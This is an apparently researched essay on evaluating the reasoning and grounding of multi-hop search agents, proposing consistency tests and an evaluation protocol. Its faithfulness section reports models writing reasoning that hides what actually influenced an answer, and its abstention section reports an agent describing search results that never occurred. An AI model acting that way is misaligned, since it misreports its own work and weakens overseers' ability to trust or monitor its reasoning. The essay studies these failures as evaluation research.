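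The other 32 trajectories had low scores but correct answers. Some made unnecessary searches, including one that made many near-identical ones. A smaller group relied on unverified memory that happened to be correct. Only the reliance on memory is a problem for grounding, since a wasteful search can still support the answer. A low score doesn't distinguish the two groups, so someone has to read the trajectories.

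### Benchmarks with marked steps

Steps are easier to check when the dataset includes the correct intermediate answers. *FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 200 questions about shares, funds and the economy, each with one to six hops, and 572 labelled step answers in total. Each intermediate answer is exact, such as a company or a reporting date, and the next hop depends on it. Sixteen financial experts confirmed every step answer using public search engines.

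Without search tools, no model scored above 8.1%, so models can answer few of these questions from memory. With search tools, the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 67.3%, compared with 81.7% for human experts. On six-hop questions, the best model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 38.0%, compared with 64.4% for the experts. These models date from late 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

The scoring rule is less suited to testing coherence than the data. A right final answer earns a full point without any check of the steps. After a wrong one, the score is half the share of intermediate answers that the response contains:

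score = 0.5 × (intermediate answers right) / (intermediate answers marked)

The *Parasite* question has two intermediate answers, Bong Joon-ho and Daegu. An agent that finds both but misreads the year gets 0.5. One that finds Bong but takes his birthplace to be Seoul gets 0.25. One that guesses the correct answer, "2011", gets 1. The rule therefore measures how far a failed attempt got, but not whether a successful one was sound. Applying the same step check to correct answers would fix this, and the intermediate answers it needs are already marked.

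*MC-SEARCH* marks the evidence as well as the answers for its 3,333 questions, which require text and often images and average about 3.8 hops. To make sure each hop was necessary, Ning, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed its evidence and measured whether a model's answer got worse. They also kept a hop if it named something a later sub-question needed, as the film page names Bong in the *Parasite* question.

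One measure is the share of marked steps for which the agent retrieved exactly the marked evidence. On text-only chains, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for only 21.6% of steps. Another measure is the difference between the number of steps the agent took and the number marked.

### Valid routes that nobody marked

An agent may also solve a question by a route that the dataset's makers didn't mark. For the *Parasite* question, it could find Bong's name on the festival's awards list instead of the film's page. It could start from the list of host cities and look for one where the film's director was born. Or it might find both the director's name and his birthplace in a newspaper profile, covering two hops with one page. All three routes can be sound, but a strict comparison with the marked pages and steps would penalize each.

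Ning and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by ensuring that each question had only one route to its answer. They had a language model look for other facts or images that could answer a sub-question, and removed these from the collection the agents search. But the model looked only within the same group of related pages, while the agents could search about 784,000 documents and 390,000 images, so some alternative evidence probably remained.

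Even with the right evidence, several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained most from retrieval when they took one or two more steps than the marked route. The extra steps may have repaired a poor search, but the step-count measure counts them as departures from the correct process. The measure has some use, since four or more extra steps did lower accuracy, but it shouldn't count a single repair as a fault.

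Marking facts instead of pages makes the steps much easier to check. A checker can then accept any retrieved source for the fact that Bong was born in Daegu, whatever order the agent found the facts in. It still needs a way to handle routes through a different bridge entity. A practical approach is to accept steps that match the marked facts automatically and have the rest reviewed by a person, or by a judge whose decisions have been tested against people's.

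### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

All these checks are limited because the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and a step can be grounded without being faithful. Suppose a model recalls "2011" as soon as it reads the *Parasite* question, then searches for Bong, Daegu and the championships and writes a tidy chain of steps. GraphRail would find every claim grounded and SearchAtlas would draw the ideal graph, although the model had its answer before the first search.

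Training gives models no direct reason to write a faithful account of their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning generally shapes the reasoning text only through its contribution to a highly rewarded final answer. Training therefore reinforces reasoning that helps the model answer well, whether or not it describes the real cause of the answer. Process rewards reward the steps themselves, but a model could learn to write steps that merely look good to the scorer.

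The easier a hop is for a model, the less the model's written reasoning reveals about how it made that hop. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing, the model has to do at least some of the reasoning in the text. It may not need the text for short chains of familiar facts, since Gemini 3 Pro could already answer many two-hop questions without written steps.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports how much the model's reasoning reveals in ordinary use, when nothing prompts it to hide anything. In one type of test, OpenAI made a controlled change to a task, such as adding a hint, and a second model judged from Astra's reasoning whether the change had influenced the answer. The score combines how often the second model correctly detected an influence with how often it correctly found none, so a model that flagged every case would get no credit.

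Averaged over all the tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning often left out the evidence that the second model needed, and was more often empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length.

In a few tests the gap remained. On one set of health questions, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that information. A search agent would do the equivalent if it answered from memory and cited a retrieved page as the reason. Astra's final answers to those health questions, however, acknowledged the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a checker should read the final answer as well as the reasoning.

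Britain's AI Security Institute also examined Astra's reasoning, in tests that OpenAI includes in the card. It found the text generally understandable but more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. These tests used single exchanges, but the institute saw early signs that the reasoning becomes harder to read in later turns of a longer task. Search agents take many turns, so this could affect them more.

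The institute also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition mathematics problems that take people 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve about half of those that take people 3.6 minutes. Some of the increase may come from problems that Astra saw in training. If even part of it is real, a frontier model can do much more reasoning between written steps than the small agents in most step-checking studies can, so a missing step in its text is weaker evidence that the step is missing from its reasoning.

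Outside researchers may not see the model's reasoning. OpenAI's interface offers summaries of it, but in the institute's tests up to 80% of these were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. A log of the queries, the retrieved pages and the order in which they arrived is more dependable, because the software records these regardless of what the model writes. Researchers can use the log to confirm that Bong's page was in the context before the agent named Daegu, but not that the agent named Daegu because of the page.

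## Which tests would show logical coherence?

Average accuracy can't show whether a system reasons coherently, because systems that behave very differently can have the same average. Suppose two systems each score 70% on 100 questions. System A always solves the same 70 and always fails the other 30. System B has a 70% chance of solving any question each time it tries. One run can give both the same score, but five runs separate them:

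| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Questions right in all five runs | 70% | 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% |
| Questions right in at least one run | 70% | 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8% |

System B is more useful when someone can recognise a right answer, because they can run it until it succeeds. Otherwise, System A is safer, provided they know which questions it can handle.

Repeating a question tests a system's reliability but not its reasoning. System A may have memorized its 70 correct answers, and it repeats its 30 mistakes just as reliably. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect errors by sampling several answers to the same question from models without search. The answers this method flagged were usually wrong, but it missed too many other errors to be very useful.

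A test of coherence should change one thing and predict what a coherent system would then do. The *Parasite* question allows four such tests:

| Change | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Ask each sub-question separately | Bong Joon-ho, Daegu, 2011 |
| Edit the documents so that Bong was born in Doha | 2019 |
| Remove every document that gives his birthplace | abstain, or say that the answer comes from memory |
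| Reword the question or reorder the documents | 2011 |

### Asking the sub-questions separately

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether systems that answer a multi-hop question can also answer its parts. They split 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions each and checked the results by hand. They then gave three leading systems of the time the full question and both sub-questions, with the same paragraphs. When a system got the full question right, it got at least one sub-question wrong in 50% to 60% of cases. These figures use exact match, which exaggerates the problem a little because it counts "1986 to 2013" as wrong when the reference is "from 1986 to 2013". With a looser match, the range was 38% to 49%.

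One system was asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. It correctly answered 1999, but when asked for the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year by matching the band's name. When any of the three systems answered a full question correctly but missed a sub-question, it most often got the first sub-question wrong and the second right, as expected given the shortcuts in HotpotQA.

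Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, repeated the test on large language models, using 300 two-hop questions about Wikipedia passages that they had rewritten with false facts. Their results also make it possible to work out the compositionality gap, in the last column:

| Model | Full question right | Of these, a sub-question wrong | Both sub-questions right | Of these, full question wrong |
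|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 57% | 22.6% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 44.3% | 18% | 48.6% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 54.1% | 16% | 55.0% | 18% |

The stronger models were much less likely to answer a question correctly without getting the underlying facts right. However, o1-preview still failed a sub-question for about one in six of the questions it answered correctly.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on longer chains. Each of its 967 questions has four hops, at least one of which involves arithmetic, and four answer options. The models received no documents. When GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning, it got 93.8% of the first steps right, 95.7% of the second, 92.7% of the third and 79.6% of the fourth, with any earlier answers filled in. It got 70.8% of the full questions right, also with written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern and got 73.1% of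 the full questions right.

Models may do poorly at the fourth step because its sub-questions are harder, though Gu and colleagues see a bottleneck late in the chain. One of these sub-questions asks which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968, which requires subtraction as well as a fact. Without written reasoning, the error rate at step four rose by only 4.7 points, to 33.0%, when models had to build on their own earlier answers instead of the right ones, so most of the errors at that step didn't come from earlier mistakes. Models also had trouble combining the steps. Even when they could answer all four sub-questions, they got only about 60% of the full questions right without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised that by 21.9 points.

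A failed sub-question suggests that the system took a shortcut but doesn't prove it, since the sub-question may be badly worded. Answering the sub-questions correctly doesn't prove that the system made the hops either, because a sub-question such as "Where was Bong Joon-ho born?" supplies a name that the system had to find for itself when answering the original question.

Checking the intermediate answers from the original attempt avoids that mismatch. *ConRAG* (2026) reports such a check for a retrieval system that stores the answer to each hop and passes it to the next. Even when every stored intermediate answer to a MuSiQue question was right, the final answer was right only 73.6% of the time.

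### Altering a document

To run this test on the *Parasite* question, a researcher changes Bong's birthplace to Doha in every document that gives it. Doha hosted the championships in 2019, so the answer should change from 2011 to 2019. If one page still gives Daegu as his birthplace, the documents contradict each other and the test is invalid. Helsinki and Tokyo would be bad choices for the new birthplace, because each has hosted twice and the question would have two right answers.

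Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, altered whole chains in this way. They kept MuSiQue's questions and had a language model replace every answer in the chain with an invented one, then rewrite the supporting paragraphs to match. In the hardest version they also added false trails, with one branching off at each hop. The prompt told models to answer only from the supplied text:

| Documents supplied | Qwen2.5-7B, exact match | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact match |
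|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 35.0% | 59.1% |
| Altered supporting paragraphs | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| Altered paragraphs and false trails | 19.3% | 44.3% |
| None, scored against the altered answers | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper also gives 47.7% for Gemini with false trails, but 44.3% agrees with its scores by number of hops.

Gemini's eight-point drop has at least two possible explanations. The model may have answered from memory, or the rewritten paragraphs may have been less clear than the originals. A researcher can tell these apart by counting how often the model gave the original answer and how often it gave something else.

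The averages also don't show how many questions Gemini got right in both versions. With 59.1% right on one version and 50.9% on the other, that share could be anything from 10% to 51%. It matters most for coherence because it measures how often Gemini correctly changed its answer when the documents changed.

*Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) examined the cases in which a model kept its original answer after an edit. In all of them, the model reasoned correctly but used the true fact from memory instead of the altered one. On the *Parasite* question, it would look for the birthplace, then write "Daegu" even though the birthplace on the edited page is Doha. A wrong final answer alone can't show that the logic was sound and that the error came from a step not based on the page.

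A model that has learned where Bong was born has good reason to distrust a page altered to put his birthplace in Qatar. Researchers should therefore ask for the answer according to the documents and accept "2019 according to these documents, though Bong was born in Daegu". They can instead alter obscure facts that the model hasn't learned, but this doesn't test whether it follows the documents over its memory. By contrast, *LastingBench* (2025) describes a method that picks, from several rewrites of a passage, the one that most strongly contradicts what the model has learned. This makes the test demanding, but it also selects the cases in which distrust is most reasonable.

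The test should check that the new answer is correct, not only that it changed. A system that always gives the year of the following championships by mistake would answer 2013 for Daegu and 2022 for Doha. Its answers would depend on the birthplace, as they should, but both would be wrong.

### Removing a document

MuSiQue's unanswerable questions already provide this test. Trivedi and colleagues score each one together with its answerable copy. A system gets no credit for the pair unless it correctly judges which copy has enough evidence, so a system that always answers or always abstains scores zero. One of the researchers judged 50 copies by hand and agreed with 45 of the labels, so a few labels may be wrong.

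Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, extended the idea to search agents. For each of 300 HotpotQA questions, they removed the gold articles from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, along with any other passage that contained the answer. The agents could still search, but a right answer could come only from memory:

| Agent | Abstained | Right from memory | Wrong |
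|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.3% | 3.3% | 55.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 9.3% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 28.3% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0% | 41.3% | 49.7% |

Nearly all the remaining runs ended without an answer. The scoring relied on matching text, so it probably counted some right answers as wrong.

The two strongest agents almost never abstained. Adding an instruction to answer "unknown" when there was no supporting evidence raised Opus's abstention rate to 20.0%, but its right answers fell by 12.3 points and its wrong ones by only 5.7. Opus was following the instruction, since none of the answers it dropped had evidence behind them, yet a user who only wanted right answers would have lost more than they gained. A high abstention rate is therefore not a good result in itself, and researchers need to report whether the abstentions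 replaced right or wrong answers.

Chandradevan and colleagues also made the search tool return a message that it had found nothing reliable. Qwen3-32B then abstained every time, and Opus abstained 4.7% of the time. Search-R1 hardly ever abstained on either dataset. In 72% of its wrong answers after such a message, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned, which is a clear example of an ungrounded step.

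Real searches rarely give such a clear signal. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained evidence for abstaining. An agent usually has to conclude from a series of unhelpful results that the fact isn't there.

Partial evidence is harder to score. When Pagadala and colleagues supplied passages from relevant documents that lacked the answer, average abstention ranged from 0.2% for Nemotron to 42.6% for Gemma. Those averages include the conditions that replayed a model's earlier mistake. A model can also sometimes infer an answer that no passage states, so 100% abstention is not the right target. Researchers should confirm that the question can't be answered from the remaining documents. They should also run each agent on the complete documents, because an agent that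 abstains on everything would otherwise appear careful.

### Rewording the question

A coherent system should give the same answer to two questions that mean the same thing. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang et al., 2023) tests one kind of rewording, replacing part of a question with the model's own answer to that part. If a model says that Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*, it should give the same answer whether a question mentions "the director of *Parasite*" or "Bong Joon-ho".

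GPT-4 passed less than 50% of the time on nested arithmetic and less than 65% of the time when turning questions about US geography into database queries. To pass, a model also had to answer the replaced part correctly, so the rates combine consistency with accuracy. On arithmetic, though, 90% of the inconsistencies across models occurred when the model got that part right and only its two final answers differed.

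More recently, Madhwal and colleagues compared models' answers to 1,433 questions from six multi-hop datasets. Each model answered from memory, first directly and then by working through a checked list of sub-questions. The two answers agreed only about 70% of the time, even for frontier models such as GPT-5.1. On MuSiQue, about 16% of GPT-5.1's correct answers changed when it worked through all the sub-questions in one response, and about 24% when it received them one at a time. Some of the original answers may have come from shortcuts that the sub-questions didn't allow.

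Disagreement between a model's two answers is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the right answer. In 67% of the frontier-model disagreements that researchers sorted by hand, both answers were wrong. A model can also pass the test by making the same mistake both ways.

The wording of the documents can also matter. For CofCA, Wu and colleagues rewrote HotpotQA passages in two stages, first replacing names and other key facts, then translating the text into Chinese and back. GPT-4's exact match fell from 71.4% to 65.6% after the first stage and to 63.5% after the second. o1-preview's fell from 78.4% to 71.6% and then to 68.2%. The second stage should have changed only the wording, so a perfectly consistent model would have scored the same after it. But translation can drop details, and CofCA's procedure includes writing new questions to fit the altered passages, so the models may not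 be responsible for the whole decline.

Every test that rewords questions should also repeat them unchanged for comparison. If 90% of a system's right answers are still right when the questions are repeated exactly, and 85% when they are reworded, the rewording accounts for only five of the 15 points lost. A system that often changes its answers to identical questions would look inconsistent under rewording even if the wording had no effect on it.

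The same control works for reordering documents. Reordering works best with documents supplied directly to the model, because shuffling an agent's search results also changes which pages it is likely to open. None of these studies measures the effect of order separately. Pagadala and colleagues kept the passages in the same order in every version of a question so that order couldn't affect their comparisons.

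### A protocol

These tests are most informative when researchers run them on the same questions and systems. A reasonable protocol would be:

1. Freeze the document collection and confirm that it contains the evidence for every question.
2. Choose 500 questions, with about equal numbers of two, three and four hops.
3. Prepare three more versions of each question: one reworded, one with an altered document and one with a needed document missing.
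4. Give every system the same limits on searches, tokens and number of agents.
5. Run every version five times. Also ask the original questions with search switched off, to get a closed-book baseline, and ask the sub-questions separately.
6. Score the answer and the evidence together for each run.
7. Compare systems question by question, and give a confidence interval for every result.

A frozen document collection lets testers tell where a system lost evidence. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes a set of 1,062 documents that includes every source needed to answer its questions. If a system misses a source, either the search didn't find it or the agent didn't cite it. BrowseComp-Plus, from Chen and colleagues, is a larger collection of the same kind.

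Comparing accuracy by number of hops requires enough long questions. A random sample of 500 from MuSiQue's development set would include only about 84 four-hop questions, and a score of 70% on those would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. If the 500 were split equally among two, three and four hops, the uncertainty would be about 7 points at each length. The number of distractors should also be the same at each length. In CRiT-QA, Gemini scored 44.9% on two-hop questions and 40.7% on four-hop ones, but the longer questions also had more distractors, so the extra hops may not explain the whole drop.

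Matched budgets matter because many methods gain accuracy by using more computation. Madhwal and colleagues' method, which compares direct and step-by-step answers, used 5.6 to 5.9 times as many tokens as a single answer. Sampling the same question repeatedly used 6.5 times as many, so it is a fairer baseline than a single answer.

For a system that gets 70% of 500 questions right, the 95% margin of error is:

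1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 4 percentage points

Five runs per question make 2,500 runs, and treating them all as independent would shrink the margin to 1.8 points. That is correct for System B, whose result varies from run to run, but System A's later runs only repeat the first, so its margin is still 4 points. A bootstrap handles both cases. The researcher draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, keeps all five runs of each, and recalculates the score. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Pagadala et al. and Chandradevan et al. both resample questions this way.

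Pairing results by question makes comparisons between systems more precise. Suppose one system gets 350 of 500 questions right in a single run and another gets 365, a lead of 3 points. If they answered different sets of 500 questions, the margin of error on that lead would be about 5.6 points, so the lead could easily be chance. If they answered the same questions, and only the second system was right on 30 of them and only the first on 15, the margin of error would fall to 2.6 points, and the lead would probably be real. McNemar's test, which Roh and Han used to measure the effect of forced reading, relies on these 45 questions where the systems differ.

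Tests also need to score the answer and evidence together for each run. If a system gets 70% of answers right and finds complete evidence 80% of the time, it could have done both on anywhere from 50% to 70% of questions. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) sets such a joint target for training, requiring a correct answer and a reasoning trace that is consistent and grounded in the documents it cites. Automatic checkers such as GraphRail and SearchAtlas can do some of the scoring if researchers also report how often the checker agrees with people.

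The strictest summary is the share of questions on which a system responds as expected to all four versions. If a system handles each version correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would pass about 66% of questions (0.9⁴). Results for each version are still necessary, because a system that ignores altered documents needs a different fix from one that never abstains.

### What the protocol would cost

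Running four versions of 500 questions five times each takes 10,000 runs per system. Roh and Han allowed up to 128,000 tokens per run. If every run used that many, the total cost would be $6,400 at Claude Opus 5's list price of $5 per million input tokens. It would be $50,000 at a million tokens per run, and $500,000 at the 10 million that Anthropic allowed on BrowseComp. These figures leave out the higher price of output tokens and any discount for cached text. The closed-book runs and separate sub-questions would add comparatively little.

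Preparing the questions takes many hours of human work. Omanic's ten annotators spent about 300 hours checking 1,172 questions, or about 15 minutes per question. At that rate, checking all 2,000 versions would take around 500 hours. Altered documents might take longer, because someone must confirm that no other page reveals the original fact. But the questions can be reused for every system tested until they leak. Phrasing the questions costs much less. Trivedi and colleagues paid crowd workers about $11,000 to write MuSiQue's nearly 25,000 answerable questions from existing sub-questions.

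A smaller version would still be worth running. With 200 questions, four versions and two runs each, the computation would cost about $1,000 at Roh and Han's limit. The margin of error would be at most about 7 points, which is too wide to rank similar systems, but the test could still identify an agent that almost never abstains.

### Do only right answers matter?

One objection is that users want right answers and have no reason to care how a system reaches them. If a system gets 95% of realistic questions right, testing its reasoning may seem like an expensive distraction. Testing could even do harm if it led developers to make a good system search for facts it could already supply.

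But three of the four tests score only the final response. Altering a document, removing one and rewording a question all create new situations with an expected outcome. Even someone who cares only about outcomes should want to know how a system performs in those situations if its users will face them. For example, a company may change its refund rules, or some of its records may be missing. Until the rules change, a system that remembers them could score just as well as one that reads the documents.

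Opus 5.5, for example, answered 58.3% of the HotpotQA questions correctly when the evidence was available. When the evidence was removed, it still gave an answer 91% of the time, and only 45% of those answers were right. The score on the intact collection doesn't measure how often a model answers when the evidence is missing.

The objection is stronger against the sub-question test and the scoring of evidence, which do examine the process. Accuracy on a representative sample is probably enough where answering from memory is acceptable. Someone who has to defend a medical or legal answer to others needs more than that, because a correct answer with an invented source is of little use to them.
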